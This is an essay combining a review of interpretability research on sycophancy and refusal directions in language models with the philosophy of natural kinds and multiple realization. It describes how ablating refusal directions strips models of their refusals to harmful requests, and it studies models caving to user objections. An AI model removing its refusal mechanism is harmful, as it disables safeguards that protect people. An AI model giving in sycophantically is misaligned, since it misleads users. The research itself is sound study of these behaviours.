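The two kinds of sycophancy that Baez and colleagues compared are closer to a single disposition. In both, the model takes a position, the user objects, and the model gives in. The objections came from the same list of ten phrases, such as "That's plain wrong." The two kinds differ only in whether the first message contains a factual error or a strong opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the steering vectors for the two kinds of sycophancy were almost perpendicular, but in Gemma-3-12B they pointed in nearly the same direction. The table compares how well probes and steering vectors worked on the kind of sycophancy they came from and on the other kind.

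| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Detecting factual sycophancy: own probe / other probe | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.70 |
| Detecting opinion sycophancy: own probe / other probe | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.61 |
| Change in factual sycophancy: own vector / other vector | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy: own vector / other vector | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |

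In Gemma, the choice of vector made almost no difference. Sycophancy therefore appears to rest on one mechanism in Gemma and more than one in Llama. If this is right, the number varies between language models, and researchers have to count the mechanisms in each model separately. How often a model gives in doesn't show how many mechanisms it has. Gemma gave in on 74% of facts but only 26% of opinions, although both kinds of sycophancy seem to share a direction. Llama's rates were much closer together, at 34% and 44%, even though its sycophancy appears divided.

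The steering results for Llama are more mixed than its cosine suggests, because only the opinion vector was clearly selective. The factual vector may be poor, and the researchers suspect it picked up irrelevant features of the conversations.

Wording may explain part of the result for Gemma. The researchers trained a simple classifier on only the words of the replies, not the activations. It detected Gemma's sycophancy with scores of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, nearly as high as the probes' scores. In the paper's examples, Gemma tells the user "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" after a factual dispute and "You're right to push back" after a dispute about museums. A direction for such stock phrases would transfer well between facts and opinions, and adding it might make the model give in on both. The same classifier scored lower on Llama, at 0.88 for facts and 0.84 for opinions.

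The steering vectors and their cosine also come from only one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering had the greatest effect there. In the experiment on genuine and sycophantic agreement, the cosine between two directions fell from 0.99 at one layer to 0.07 at another in the same model. Some of the difference between the cosines for Gemma and Llama could come from measuring them at different stages of processing. A cosine for every layer would be more informative than one per model. This objection applies less to the probes, because the researchers trained them on activations from all layers.

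In both models, a probe could also tell conversations about facts from conversations about opinions almost perfectly, and it could do this just as well when the model had not given in. The models evidently represent what kind of conversation they are in. They would do so even if all their sycophancy had a single mechanism, so this result is not evidence for two.

### Three reasons for giving in

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, varied the apparent motive for agreeing instead of the subject. They placed Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations with some social pressure to agree, each time using the system prompt to give it one of three personas: warm and accommodating, flattering and approval-seeking, or anxious and conflict-avoiding. The replies were similar. An AI judge that read only the text picked the right label from five options 57.8% of the time. But a probe on the model's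 activations identified the persona perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

This perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts described the personas in different words and the activations would reflect those words in any case. A probe still scored 96.7% when the prompts left out the personas and instead used situations written to bring out one motive or another. But those situations also differed in wording, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have picked up regularities in the text.

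Their experiments on components give more evidence about mechanisms. They ablated 96 attention heads and found 26 that mattered more for the warm persona than for the other two, but none that mattered especially for either of the others. Ablating the most important heads for the warm persona together caused less than 5% of the disruption that removing the whole layer would cause. All three personas relied mostly on the same heads, and their activations shared a dominant direction.

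They also tested the directions that distinguish each persona from the neutral model. Adding eight such directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour for the flattering persona, 86% for the warm one and 40% for the anxious one. Removing the directions from a run with the persona had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer. The directions can produce the behaviour, but the model does not depend on them. Jain and colleagues conclude that distinct representations do not imply distinct circuits. The same caution applies to sycophancy in Llama until someone finds the components behind its two directions.

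### The single direction for refusal

Early research suggested that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found this direction in chat models by comparing their average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They reported that it was necessary and sufficient for refusal in each model, since removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

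Even if this result holds without exception, it does not show that refusal has a single mechanism. Several parts of the network might detect different kinds of harm and all write along the same direction. The direction would then be a bottleneck for refusals produced by several mechanisms. The fact that one direction is sufficient also does not rule out other sufficient directions, just as either poison in the vial would be enough on its own.

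### When are two directions independent?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many other directions with the same effect on refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions in which nearly any direction influences refusal. A cone here is the set of all directions made by adding positive amounts of a few perpendicular ones. Larger models seemed to have room for cones with more dimensions, which the researchers suggest is because their residual streams are wider. The largest Qwen model they studied uses 5,120 numbers per token, and the smallest uses 1,536.

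Perpendicular directions are often taken to be independent. If *r* and *v* are perpendicular and *v* has length 1, removing *v* from an activation *x* leaves the amount of *r* unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x \quad\text{if}\quad r \cdot v = 0$$

But this holds only at the layer where the removal happens. A later neuron might respond to *v* and write along *r*, in which case removing *v* would reduce *r* in the layers that follow. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

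They therefore proposed a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing one never changes how strongly the activations express the other:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v\big)$$

for every layer *l* under study, where $x^{(l)}$ is the ordinary activation and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation in a run without *v*. They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition with respect to one another and to the original direction. Each further direction had a weaker effect. In a small Gemma model, the effects partly added up, as one would expect if the directions influenced different parts of the process.

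These findings refute the claim that only one direction controls refusal. The researchers' conclusion that refusal rests on several mechanisms is less certain, because independent directions might all act through a single later component. The researchers also acknowledge that they optimised all the directions to produce the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

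It is also unclear how much the model uses these directions when nobody intervenes, since the researchers found them by optimisation rather than from the model's ordinary activity. The researchers did show that specially constructed inputs can change how strongly the model expresses one of them, so text alone can affect that direction. But to be a causal basis for refusal, the direction must also contribute to ordinary refusals.

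### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. A request may be incomplete, require abilities the model doesn't have, or treat the model as a person with a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Refusals based on safety or content policy formed one cluster, and refusals of unclear or impossible requests formed another.

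Cosines of this size suggest that the kinds of refusal are partly alike, but they could arise without any likeness. For ten of the 11 kinds, the researchers compared the refused requests with harmless ones from the same pool. Suppose the average activations for two kinds of refused request and for the harmless requests each lie one unit from a common centre, in perpendicular directions *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃. The two refusal directions are then *e*₁ − *e*₃ and *e*₂ − *e*₃, and their cosine is

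$$\frac{(e_1 - e_3)\cdot(e_2 - e_3)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

although the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common except the requests that the researchers compared them with.

Steering is better evidence for a common part. Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more of the requests they should refuse and more of the harmless ones, in nearly the same proportion. In Gemma, each direction raised both rates above 90% when added strongly enough. Those results prove little, because the directions can't differ much when the model refuses almost everything. But the two rates also rose together at lower strengths, although somewhat more gradually for the kinds of refusal unrelated to safety.

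The directions differed more in how the model refused. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, while the one derived from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. Similarly, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B can be divided into components that match different categories and influence the words the model uses to refuse.

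To see what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A small core of features was active in all kinds of refusal. Many other features appeared in only one or a few kinds, such as those for legal disclaimers or for short replies that express confusion. The features the researchers linked to refusal reproduced the original directions well, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97.

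Some of the core's features seemed to concern harm in one set of requests and missing abilities in another, so a shared feature may function differently in different refusals. The core also did not account for every refusal. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, impossible or addressed to the model as a person. These remaining refusals must depend partly on something else, and they are the study's best evidence for more than one mechanism.

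Joad and colleagues also cite work by Nirmalendu Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. These resemble the backup heads in GPT-2. If the dormant features do nothing while the earlier ones work, the model's refusals do not yet rest on them.

### Refusing from ignorance

The wide range of requests in that study makes it hard to know whether two directions differ because of the refusal or the topic. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four matched requests. For example, one request in a set might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which the model should refuse because it cannot know the answer. Another might ask for the number of a real private person, which it should refuse for safety. The other two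 requests are controls, each nearly identical to one of the first two but one that the model could properly answer.

In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. This is higher than most of the cosines in the study of 11 kinds, even though each kind had a separate comparison. The researchers add that between 0.92 and 0.95 of each direction, measured by length, lies along a common direction halfway between the two. That is the same finding in another form, because for a cosine *c* the common part is always

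$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

Even two perpendicular directions would have a common part of 0.71 by this measure, so 0.92 is less impressive than it looks.

The overlap was also lopsided. A probe trained on safety refusals was right 80% to 86% of the time on refusals from ignorance. A probe trained on refusals from ignorance was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The second probe may have learned to recognise invented names and other signs that a question has no answer, which would not help it recognise refusals of dangerous questions.

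Son and colleagues describe the model as first committing to refuse and later specifying why. Features for uncertainty or safety policy become prominent mainly in the upper layers, after the layers where the two directions are most alike. But the model must have detected some reason to refuse before it committed, or it could not have distinguished the requests from their controls. The later features may therefore have more to do with wording the refusal than with deciding to refuse, which would fit the stylistic differences that Joad and colleagues found.

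### Judging harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined models' activations before they responded to requests they handled wrongly, either by answering something harmful or by refusing something harmless. At the last word of the request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

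Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No", which suggests that the model's assessment of harm had not changed.

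The second result has another possible explanation. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the study, also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words associated with refusal. "No" could be one of those words, so the steering might have kept the answer the same even if the model's assessment had changed. The result for the harmfulness direction does not have this problem, because there the answer changed.

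Even if the separation is real, it does not give refusal two bases. Judging a request harmful normally leads to refusing it, and an ordinary safety refusal needs both steps. By Prior and colleagues' definition, they are ingredients of one basis. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This is roughly the arrangement in which several detectors feed one bottleneck.

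Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, found that the bottleneck also affects people who are not asking for anything harmful. They calculated a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. They then gave the models posts by people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction separated the posts the model refused to engage with from the others, with scores of 0.88 to 0.93. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the scores were 0.73 to 0.90.

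Removing the direction almost eliminated Llama's refusals of these posts, so these refusals seem to share a mechanism with its refusals of harmful requests. In Phi, explicit refusals almost disappeared too, but in 10% to 19% of cases the model still avoided the subject, for instance by only referring the person elsewhere. These softer refusals may rest on another mechanism. In five of six comparisons, a larger share of the replies after the removal had problems such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

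Guidance written with clinicians reduced refusals and improved the replies. Goel and colleagues measured how far the guidance shifted activations along the refusal direction, then cancelled that shift while leaving the guidance in place. On one set of posts, this raised Phi's refusals from 1.7% to 10.5%, still well below the 35.3% without guidance. Llama's refusals stayed at 0.5%. The guidance must therefore work partly outside the refusal direction, apparently to different degrees in the two models.

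### Written reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and refusal can also develop in that reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied a DeepSeek model of this type with 8 billion parameters. Changing either its activations or its written reasoning had a partial effect on refusal, and changing both had a much larger effect. When they changed only the activations, the original reasoning counteracted the change. They conclude that the activations and the reasoning jointly maintain the refusal.

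This kind of plurality differs from having two mechanisms in the weights. The weights produce the written reasoning afresh for each request and then process it as further input, so it is not a lasting property of the model. Like the activations, it comes between the stimulus and the manifestation. The same part of the weights could both lead the model to write cautious reasoning and control its response to that reasoning. The experiment also covers only one model, and Yang and colleagues did not test which sentences in the reasoning made the difference.

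### Separate causes and separate wordings

The studies of refusal fit together reasonably well. Different parts of the network seem to detect different reasons for refusing, a common part turns these into a refusal, and more specialised features influence how the model words it. Damaging one detector should therefore remove one kind of refusal, and damaging the common part should weaken most kinds. If we count whole routes from request to reply, there are several, but they overlap, unlike the two poisons, each of which can kill without the other.

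Sycophancy may have a similar structure, but the evidence is weaker. The clearest case of division is in Llama, but nobody has shown that its two directions lead to different components, so both could feed a common mechanism for giving in. The shared attention heads in Gemma-2-9B make this plausible, although Gemma is a different model and the personas tested there were artificial.

A rival explanation is that some of the directions researchers have counted reflect different ways of phrasing a refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) argues that the arrangement of refusal directions reflects how developers trained the model to refuse, and that more varied opening phrases can spread refusal over more dimensions. Two models could then decide what to refuse in the same way but have different numbers of directions, because one learned a single stock apology and the other learned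 many.

The contrast between Gemma and Llama might have the same source, since the classifier given only the words did better on Gemma's replies than on Llama's. Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model to give in equally often, one with a few stock phrases and the other with varied wording. If only the second copy developed separate directions for facts and opinions, the division in Llama would be weak evidence of two mechanisms.

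## What would make several mechanisms the basis of one trait?

Imagine a model whose sycophancy divides more cleanly than Llama's seems to. It agrees with 80% of users' false factual claims because of mechanism A, and it adopts 60% of the opinions that users express because of mechanism B. Ablating A stops the model from agreeing with false claims but doesn't change how often it adopts users' opinions, and ablating B does the opposite. The mechanisms also work differently. A suppresses what the model has stored about the subject, so the model relies only on the user's claim, while B copies the user's attitude into the reply.

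Someone could know all this and still not know whether the model has one trait with two bases or two traits that share a name. Which it is depends on what makes several mechanisms the basis of one trait. That question has at least six possible answers, most of them from debates about subjects such as pain, minerals and species.

### The same role

The most permissive answer is that a model has one trait if the stimulus and the manifestation are the same, whatever mechanisms connect them. The second-order account of dispositions leads naturally to this view. In the imagined model, the stimulus is the user taking a position, and the manifestation is the model endorsing it because the user took it. Mechanism A produces this response for facts and mechanism B produces it for opinions, so on this view the model has one trait with two bases.

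However, a broad enough description can group any behaviors under one trait. If the stimulus is a user's message and the manifestation is a reply that users like, then sycophancy, politeness and accurate arithmetic are all one trait. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Block (1996) discusses the similar case of dormitivity, the property of having some property that causes sleep. The sedatives secobarbital and diazepam are both dormitive, although they differ chemically and cause sleep in different ways. A chemist who knows only that a drug is dormitive can infer almost nothing else about it.

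Block borrows an example from Jerry Fodor to explain what is missing. Advertisements used to call the cereal Wheaties "the breakfast of champions". One answer to what makes it so is that lots of champions eat it. A nutritionist might instead explain what the cereal does for them. Saying that A and B both make the model agree with users is like giving the first answer.

A defender of this view can reply by making the role more specific. Functionalists define pain by its typical causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) says they should not look for anything else that all pains share. The role of sycophancy could similarly include giving in more readily to confident users and less readily after a warning. The more the role includes, the less trivial it is that two mechanisms both fill it. But researchers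 then have to test whether A and B fill the same role, because the definition no longer settles it.

### The same basis

On the opposite view, two mechanisms give a network two traits, and the word "sycophancy" covers both. Heil holds this view about elasticity. Bucknell defends the principle behind it, that we cannot infer that a single property corresponds to a description just because the description is true.

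Kim has a more ambitious argument, which he applies to pain in humans, reptiles and imaginary Martians:

1. Things belong to one scientific kind only if they have similar causal powers.
2. When a physical basis gives a creature pain, that instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the basis.
3. The bases of pain in humans, reptiles and Martians have different causal powers.
4. So their pains do not belong to one scientific kind.

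The same argument would split the imagined model's sycophancy in two. Because A suppresses stored knowledge, it might also make the model vague about the subject later in the conversation. B might make the model imitate the user's tone. The two mechanisms would then differ in their causal powers, even though both lead to agreement. Kim also says that if alternative mechanisms in a single system carry out one psychological function, its basis would be a disjunction, which here would be A or B.

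The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith object that saying pains in different species have nothing in common amounts to denying that there is such a thing as pain. Kim replies that we can have a concept without a property that corresponds to it. People share criteria for applying the word "pain", and they often apply it correctly, so there are still pains. By the same reasoning, a user who calls the imagined model sycophantic would be right, although a theory of its sycophancy would just be a theory of A joined to a theory of B.

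It is harder to decide where to stop dividing. Even A may use partly different components for dates and for sums. Kim concedes that the basis of a mental state may differ between members of one species, and may even change in one person after a brain injury. Block keeps dividing, from pain to human pain, then to "Ned-pain" (his own), and finally to "Ned-pain-now".

Kim answers that how much individuals differ is a contingent matter. Neuroscientists look for mechanisms common to all people because they have good reason to think that people are fairly alike. If people turned out to be very different, a general human psychology might not be worth pursuing, but each person's mind would still depend on that person's brain. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the view less strict than it first appeared. By Kim's own first premise, a difference in causal powers is what divides a kind. Two mechanisms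 with different structures but very similar effects could therefore belong to one kind, so we need to know how similar the effects of A and B are.

### Jade and induction

Kim's best-known example concerns induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to new ones. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find that all of them are green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have good evidence that jadeite is green, but not that jade in general is, because they have no evidence about nephrite. So they should not expect the next piece of nephrite to be green.

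A generalisation is projectible if observed instances of it give us reason to expect the same of new instances. Kim concludes that "jade is green" is not projectible, because jade is a mixture of two kinds and not a kind itself. To illustrate the argument, Block supposes that 50,000 people with arthritis have taken ibuprofen and that it has helped all of them. Each of them also counts as having "arthritis or lupus". If their cases supported the claim that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus, they would also support its consequence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though none of them had lupus.

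Researchers studying the imagined model could make the same mistake. Suppose they test it on 50,000 false factual claims, find that a warning in the system prompt halves the rate of agreement, and report that the warning halves the model's sycophancy. But A produced every case of agreement in their data, so they have learned nothing about B unless they have reason to think that B responds the same way.

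Any kind can be divided like this. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but Kim accepts that we can still generalise about emeralds, because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. An "or" blocks induction only if the groups it joins are too different. So findings about A may still apply to B, even though the imagined model has two mechanisms.

Kim turns this into a dilemma for anyone who thinks pain is a scientific kind with many different bases. Given the laws of nature, a creature is in pain if and only if it has one of those bases. If the list of bases is too mixed to support induction, pain seems too mixed as well. If the list does support induction, nothing prevents us from identifying pain with the property of having one of those bases.

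### Fodor's reply

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1997) rejected the first half of this dilemma. As Loewer (2009) explains in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, Fodor held that evidence can support a generalisation under one description and may not support it under another, even if both descriptions apply to the same things. "Pain" is a term in psychology, but the list of pain's physical bases is not a term in any science. Psychologists can therefore generalise about pain even if they can't generalise about the list.

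Fodor's favourite example of such a generalisation is Gresham's law. If two kinds of money have the same face value, people hoard the kind that is intrinsically worth more. Coins, paper notes and electronic records have little in common physically, yet economists use the law to explain why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s.

Kim had already considered the point about descriptions in 1992, and thought it served "merely to locate a potential problem, not to resolve it". Block adds that Kim's argument needs an objective notion of evidence, one where support for a claim doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If two descriptions must apply to the same things, objective evidence about one is also evidence about the other, whichever science uses it.

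Fodor also distinguished kinds with a closed list of possible bases from kinds with an open one. In his view, only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, while a creature made of silicon might feel pain even if no such creature exists. Sycophancy is like pain, since further training could give the model a third mechanism. But Block thinks the distinction supports Kim's argument, because an open list gives us less reason to expect the next case to resemble the earlier ones. He also doubts that jade's list is closed. If geologists found a new stone that looked and behaved like jade, we might well count it as a third type.

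Loewer's objection is the most important for neural networks. He argues that Fodor must treat it as a basic fact, not settled by physics, that pain is a kind and that there are laws about it. Loewer recalls that Fodor liked to tell a story in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and lets them choose any physics that will implement those laws. Loewer finds the view "immensely implausible" because the laws of physics already determine how every particle moves, or the chances of its moving in various ways, which seems to leave nothing for extra laws to determine.

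A network's weights and architecture determine its output probabilities for every input. So if findings about one mechanism behind sycophancy carry over to another, something about the two mechanisms or how they arose must explain why. Calling sycophancy a kind of its own does not explain this.

### Block's reply

Block looks for the missing explanation in what he calls the Disney Principle, which is that the laws of nature limit how anything can do a complicated job. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real thing that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. Things that do the same job are therefore likely to be alike in other ways. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also lead different structures to behave similarly. For example, children learn fractions in many different ways and end up with much the same understanding.

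Roger Shepard's work on generalisation is Block's best example. After an animal or a person learns a response to one stimulus, the response becomes less likely as new stimuli become less similar to the first. Shepard found that the decline follows roughly the same exponential curve for pigeons seeing colours and for people hearing Morse code. He also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs, generalising along this curve would serve those needs well. We can therefore expect the same curve in the next species we study, even if its brain works differently.

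Other facts depend on how a particular brain happens to work. After losing a hand, some people feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, because the brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are next to each other. We should not expect this in a creature whose brain is arranged differently.

Block concludes that being a kind is relative and a matter of degree. Pain can be a kind with respect to features that selection favours, but hardly a kind with respect to accidents of the brain's layout. This seems the best reply to Kim, because it keeps what is right about the jade example and explains why the example misleads. Being green has nothing to do with how jadeite and nephrite came to share a name, whereas creatures in pain often face the same problems.

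Block's reply suggests an experiment on the imagined model. Suppose researchers study only false factual claims and find four regularities. The model agrees more often when the user sounds confident, when the user claims to be an expert, and when the claim comes at the end of a long message. It agrees less often after a warning about flattery. Before running any tests on opinions, the researchers predict the same four regularities there. If the predictions about confidence, expertise and warnings succeed but the one about long messages fails, A and B belong to one kind with respect to social pressure but not text layout.

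The successful predictions should also be ones that could easily have failed. Predicting that the model will agree with some opinions would not count, because we already used that fact to call both tendencies sycophancy. The predictions should be more accurate than similar ones based on an unrelated behaviour, such as how often the model apologises. Otherwise, the researchers may have found only that confident users affect everything the model does.

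### One later state

A and B might also belong to one trait because both feed a later state that controls whether the model agrees. On this view, the imagined model has one trait if it has such a state, and two if A and B reach the output separately. Refusal seems to involve a shared state of roughly this kind.

An interchange intervention could test for S. Researchers would copy the value of S from a conversation in which the model gave in about a fact into one in which it stayed neutral about an opinion. If the model then adopted the opinion, S would have the same effect in both cases, whichever mechanism normally sets it.

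But everything a language model writes depends on the final step that turns activations into probabilities, and this doesn't make all its behaviour one trait. S therefore has to be specific to sycophancy. Holding S at the value it has in honest conversations should end both kinds of sycophancy without damaging the model's grammar or its agreement with true claims.

Another worry is that if S controls the agreement, S may be the trait's only basis, and A and B may just be two ways of switching it on. S would then not unify several bases, because the trait would have only one.

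I think the worry is mistaken about what a basis has to do.

 

S alone does not make the model sycophantic, because a user's claim would never activate it if both A and B were missing. Under Prior and colleagues' definition, a basis and the stimulus must together be enough for the manifestation. The two bases are therefore A with S and B with S. Damage to S would disable both bases, so they are less independent than the two poisons in the vial, but A and B can still fail separately.

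A shared state would also explain why some predictions from facts to opinions succeed. If a confident tone acts directly on S, it should increase agreement on both facts and opinions. If it acts on A before the signal reaches S, we have no reason to expect the same effect on opinions.

### A common origin

Richard Boyd developed an account of natural kinds that fits biological species well. Tigers share many properties, but a tiger can lack any one of them, such as stripes. Tigers are a kind because these properties tend to occur together and because causes such as common descent and interbreeding keep them together. Boyd called such kinds homeostatic property clusters, after the processes by which a body keeps its temperature steady.

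The imagined model could have acquired A and B in the same way. Suppose that during fine-tuning, people gave high ratings to replies that agreed with them, whether about facts or opinions, and that this training produced both mechanisms. On this view, A and B belong to one trait because they have the same origin.

Boyd's account also requires something that maintains the cluster, and this is harder to find in a finished model, whose weights no longer change. If an engineer removes A, nothing in the model restores it, and B works as before. The account fits a series of model versions better. If developers removed A and a new round of training on the same ratings brought it back, the ratings would be maintaining the cluster across versions.

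Philosophers such as Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan use history differently, to identify something's function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. If A and B exist because agreeing with people earned high ratings, they have the same function in this sense.

To be the basis of one trait, both mechanisms must exist because of the same effect, which is difficult to establish. Being produced by the same training is not enough, because that training also produced the model's habit of apologising. Block, following Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, warns that stories about what selection favoured are easy to invent. A person running from a bear with a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the pain, even though it might seem useful for pain to seize our attention. Some features are by-products,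 like the spandrels of San Marco in Venice, the surfaces that result from putting a dome on a square base.

A could be a by-product too. Perhaps the ratings rewarded the model only for adopting opinions, and learning to do so happened to make it hold to facts less firmly. Developers could check by training two copies of the original model, using ratings that reward one copy only for agreeing about opinions and the other only for agreeing about facts. If A appeared in both copies, rewards for agreeing about facts would not be needed to explain it. A might also originate before fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can draw on structures the model already has, as it seems to do with the persona subspace.

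Another difficulty is that an exact copy could have a different history. Suppose someone happened to generate the same weights at random. The copy would agree with the same users for the same immediate reasons, but no ratings would have shaped it. It would be odd to say that the original has one trait and the copy has two.

A defender can answer that history matters because it explains why A and B are alike, while the copy is like them by luck. This is sensible, but on this answer a common origin is evidence that a trait is unified, rather than what makes it unified. The evidence is also limited. Block points out that design makes pens alike in some ways, such as not dissolving in ink, but there are no deep scientific laws about pens.

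### A pattern in the behaviour

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. This suggests a criterion that does not mention mechanisms. He illustrates the idea with six frames of black and white dots, each made from the same pattern of five black squares with varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. In most of the frames, describing the squares and then listing the exceptions takes fewer.

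Dennett applies the same idea to beliefs. We can predict that someone will duck when a brick flies towards them by supposing that they see it and want to avoid it, without tracing signals through their nerves. In his view, beliefs are real because ascribing them lets us describe behaviour so compactly and predict it so well. A trait would then be real for the same reason.

The imagined model shows how this works with numbers. Suppose we record whether it agreed in 1,000 conversations, half about facts and half about opinions. A plain list takes one bit per conversation, or 1,000 bits. If we know that the model agrees at a rate *p*, an efficient code needs on average

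$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per conversation. The overall rate is 70%, so a description with a single rate needs about 881 bits. A description with separate rates of 80% for facts and 60% for opinions needs about 846. Both are shorter than the list, even after we add a few bits to state the rates, so both pick out real patterns.

Whether one rate or two is better depends on how many conversations we are describing. Stating a second rate to the nearest ten percentage points takes about 3.5 bits. Over 1,000 conversations the second rate saves 35 bits, but over 100 it saves only 3.5, which barely offsets the bits needed to state it. We could still read the two rates as two traits or as one trait that is stronger for facts.

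Dennett accepts this kind of result. He imagines two people who bet on the same data, one using a simple pattern with more noise and the other a complicated pattern with less noise. Both can get rich, and neither has to be wrong. He thinks two interpretations of a person's beliefs could likewise be "equally real", even if they sometimes made different predictions. On his view, then, the imagined model can have one trait at one level of detail and two at another.

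The obvious objection is that any large set of data contains too many patterns. McAllister raised this problem for James Bogen and James Woodward, who held that the world contains relatively few phenomena and that scientists use data as evidence for them. He asked how we could tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. Similarly, someone who searched the model's conversations long enough would find that it agreed unusually often when the topic was rivers or the day was Tuesday.

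Dennett's emphasis on prediction rules out many of these patterns, because an accidental one will not help predict the next thousand conversations. It does not rule out all of them, but it may not have to, since a pattern that keeps predicting new behaviour is useful whatever we call it. The more serious limit is that we learn little about what produces a pattern from its success at prediction. Dennett shows this by producing nearly the same black squares in a quite different way. He scatters dots around five centres, then gives each small group of neighbouring dots the colour of its majority. A regular pattern can thus come from many small events, none of which has the pattern's shape.

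### Correlated behaviour without a common basis

Psychologists faced a similar problem with intelligence. In 1904, Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability to explain it. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability.

In Thomson's model, performance depends on a large number *N* of small causes that vary independently and are equally important. One test draws on a random share *p* of them, and another on a random share *q*. The tests then have about *Npq* causes in common, and if each score is the sum of the causes it draws on, the expected correlation is roughly

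$$r = \frac{Npq}{\sqrt{Np}\,\sqrt{Nq}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

Suppose a network has 1,000 small causes, and that agreement about facts and agreement about opinions each depend on 400 of them. By chance, the two sets will share about 160 causes. Across many versions of the network in which the strength of each cause varied independently, the two kinds of agreement would correlate at √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4.

The 160 shared causes could be called a common basis for the two kinds of agreement, but a larger set of kinds can correlate just as strongly without having one. Suppose we add eight more kinds, each drawing on its own random 400 causes. Every pair still correlates at about 0.4, and principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, would find one leading dimension that accounts for 46% of the variation among all ten. Yet the expected number of causes common to all ten is 1,000 × 0.4¹⁰, or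 about 0.1, so the network would most likely contain nothing that all ten share.

The two kinds of sycophancy can be correlated across models even if their mechanisms, A and B, have no part in common. If some developers reward agreement more strongly than others, those developers' models may have both a stronger A and a stronger B. To find out whether the two kinds share a basis, researchers have to intervene inside a single model.

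Thomson's model is a problem for anyone who infers a common mechanism from a pattern of behaviour, but Dennett does not make that inference. If the ten kinds of agreement correlate, knowing about one helps to predict the others, and that makes the pattern real in his sense, whatever causes it.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

The six views give different verdicts on the imagined model, partly because its description leaves some facts open.

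| What makes it one trait | Verdict on the imagined model | What could change or settle the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The same role | One trait | A more specific role that only A or only B fills |
| The same basis | Two traits | Evidence that A and B have much the same causal powers |
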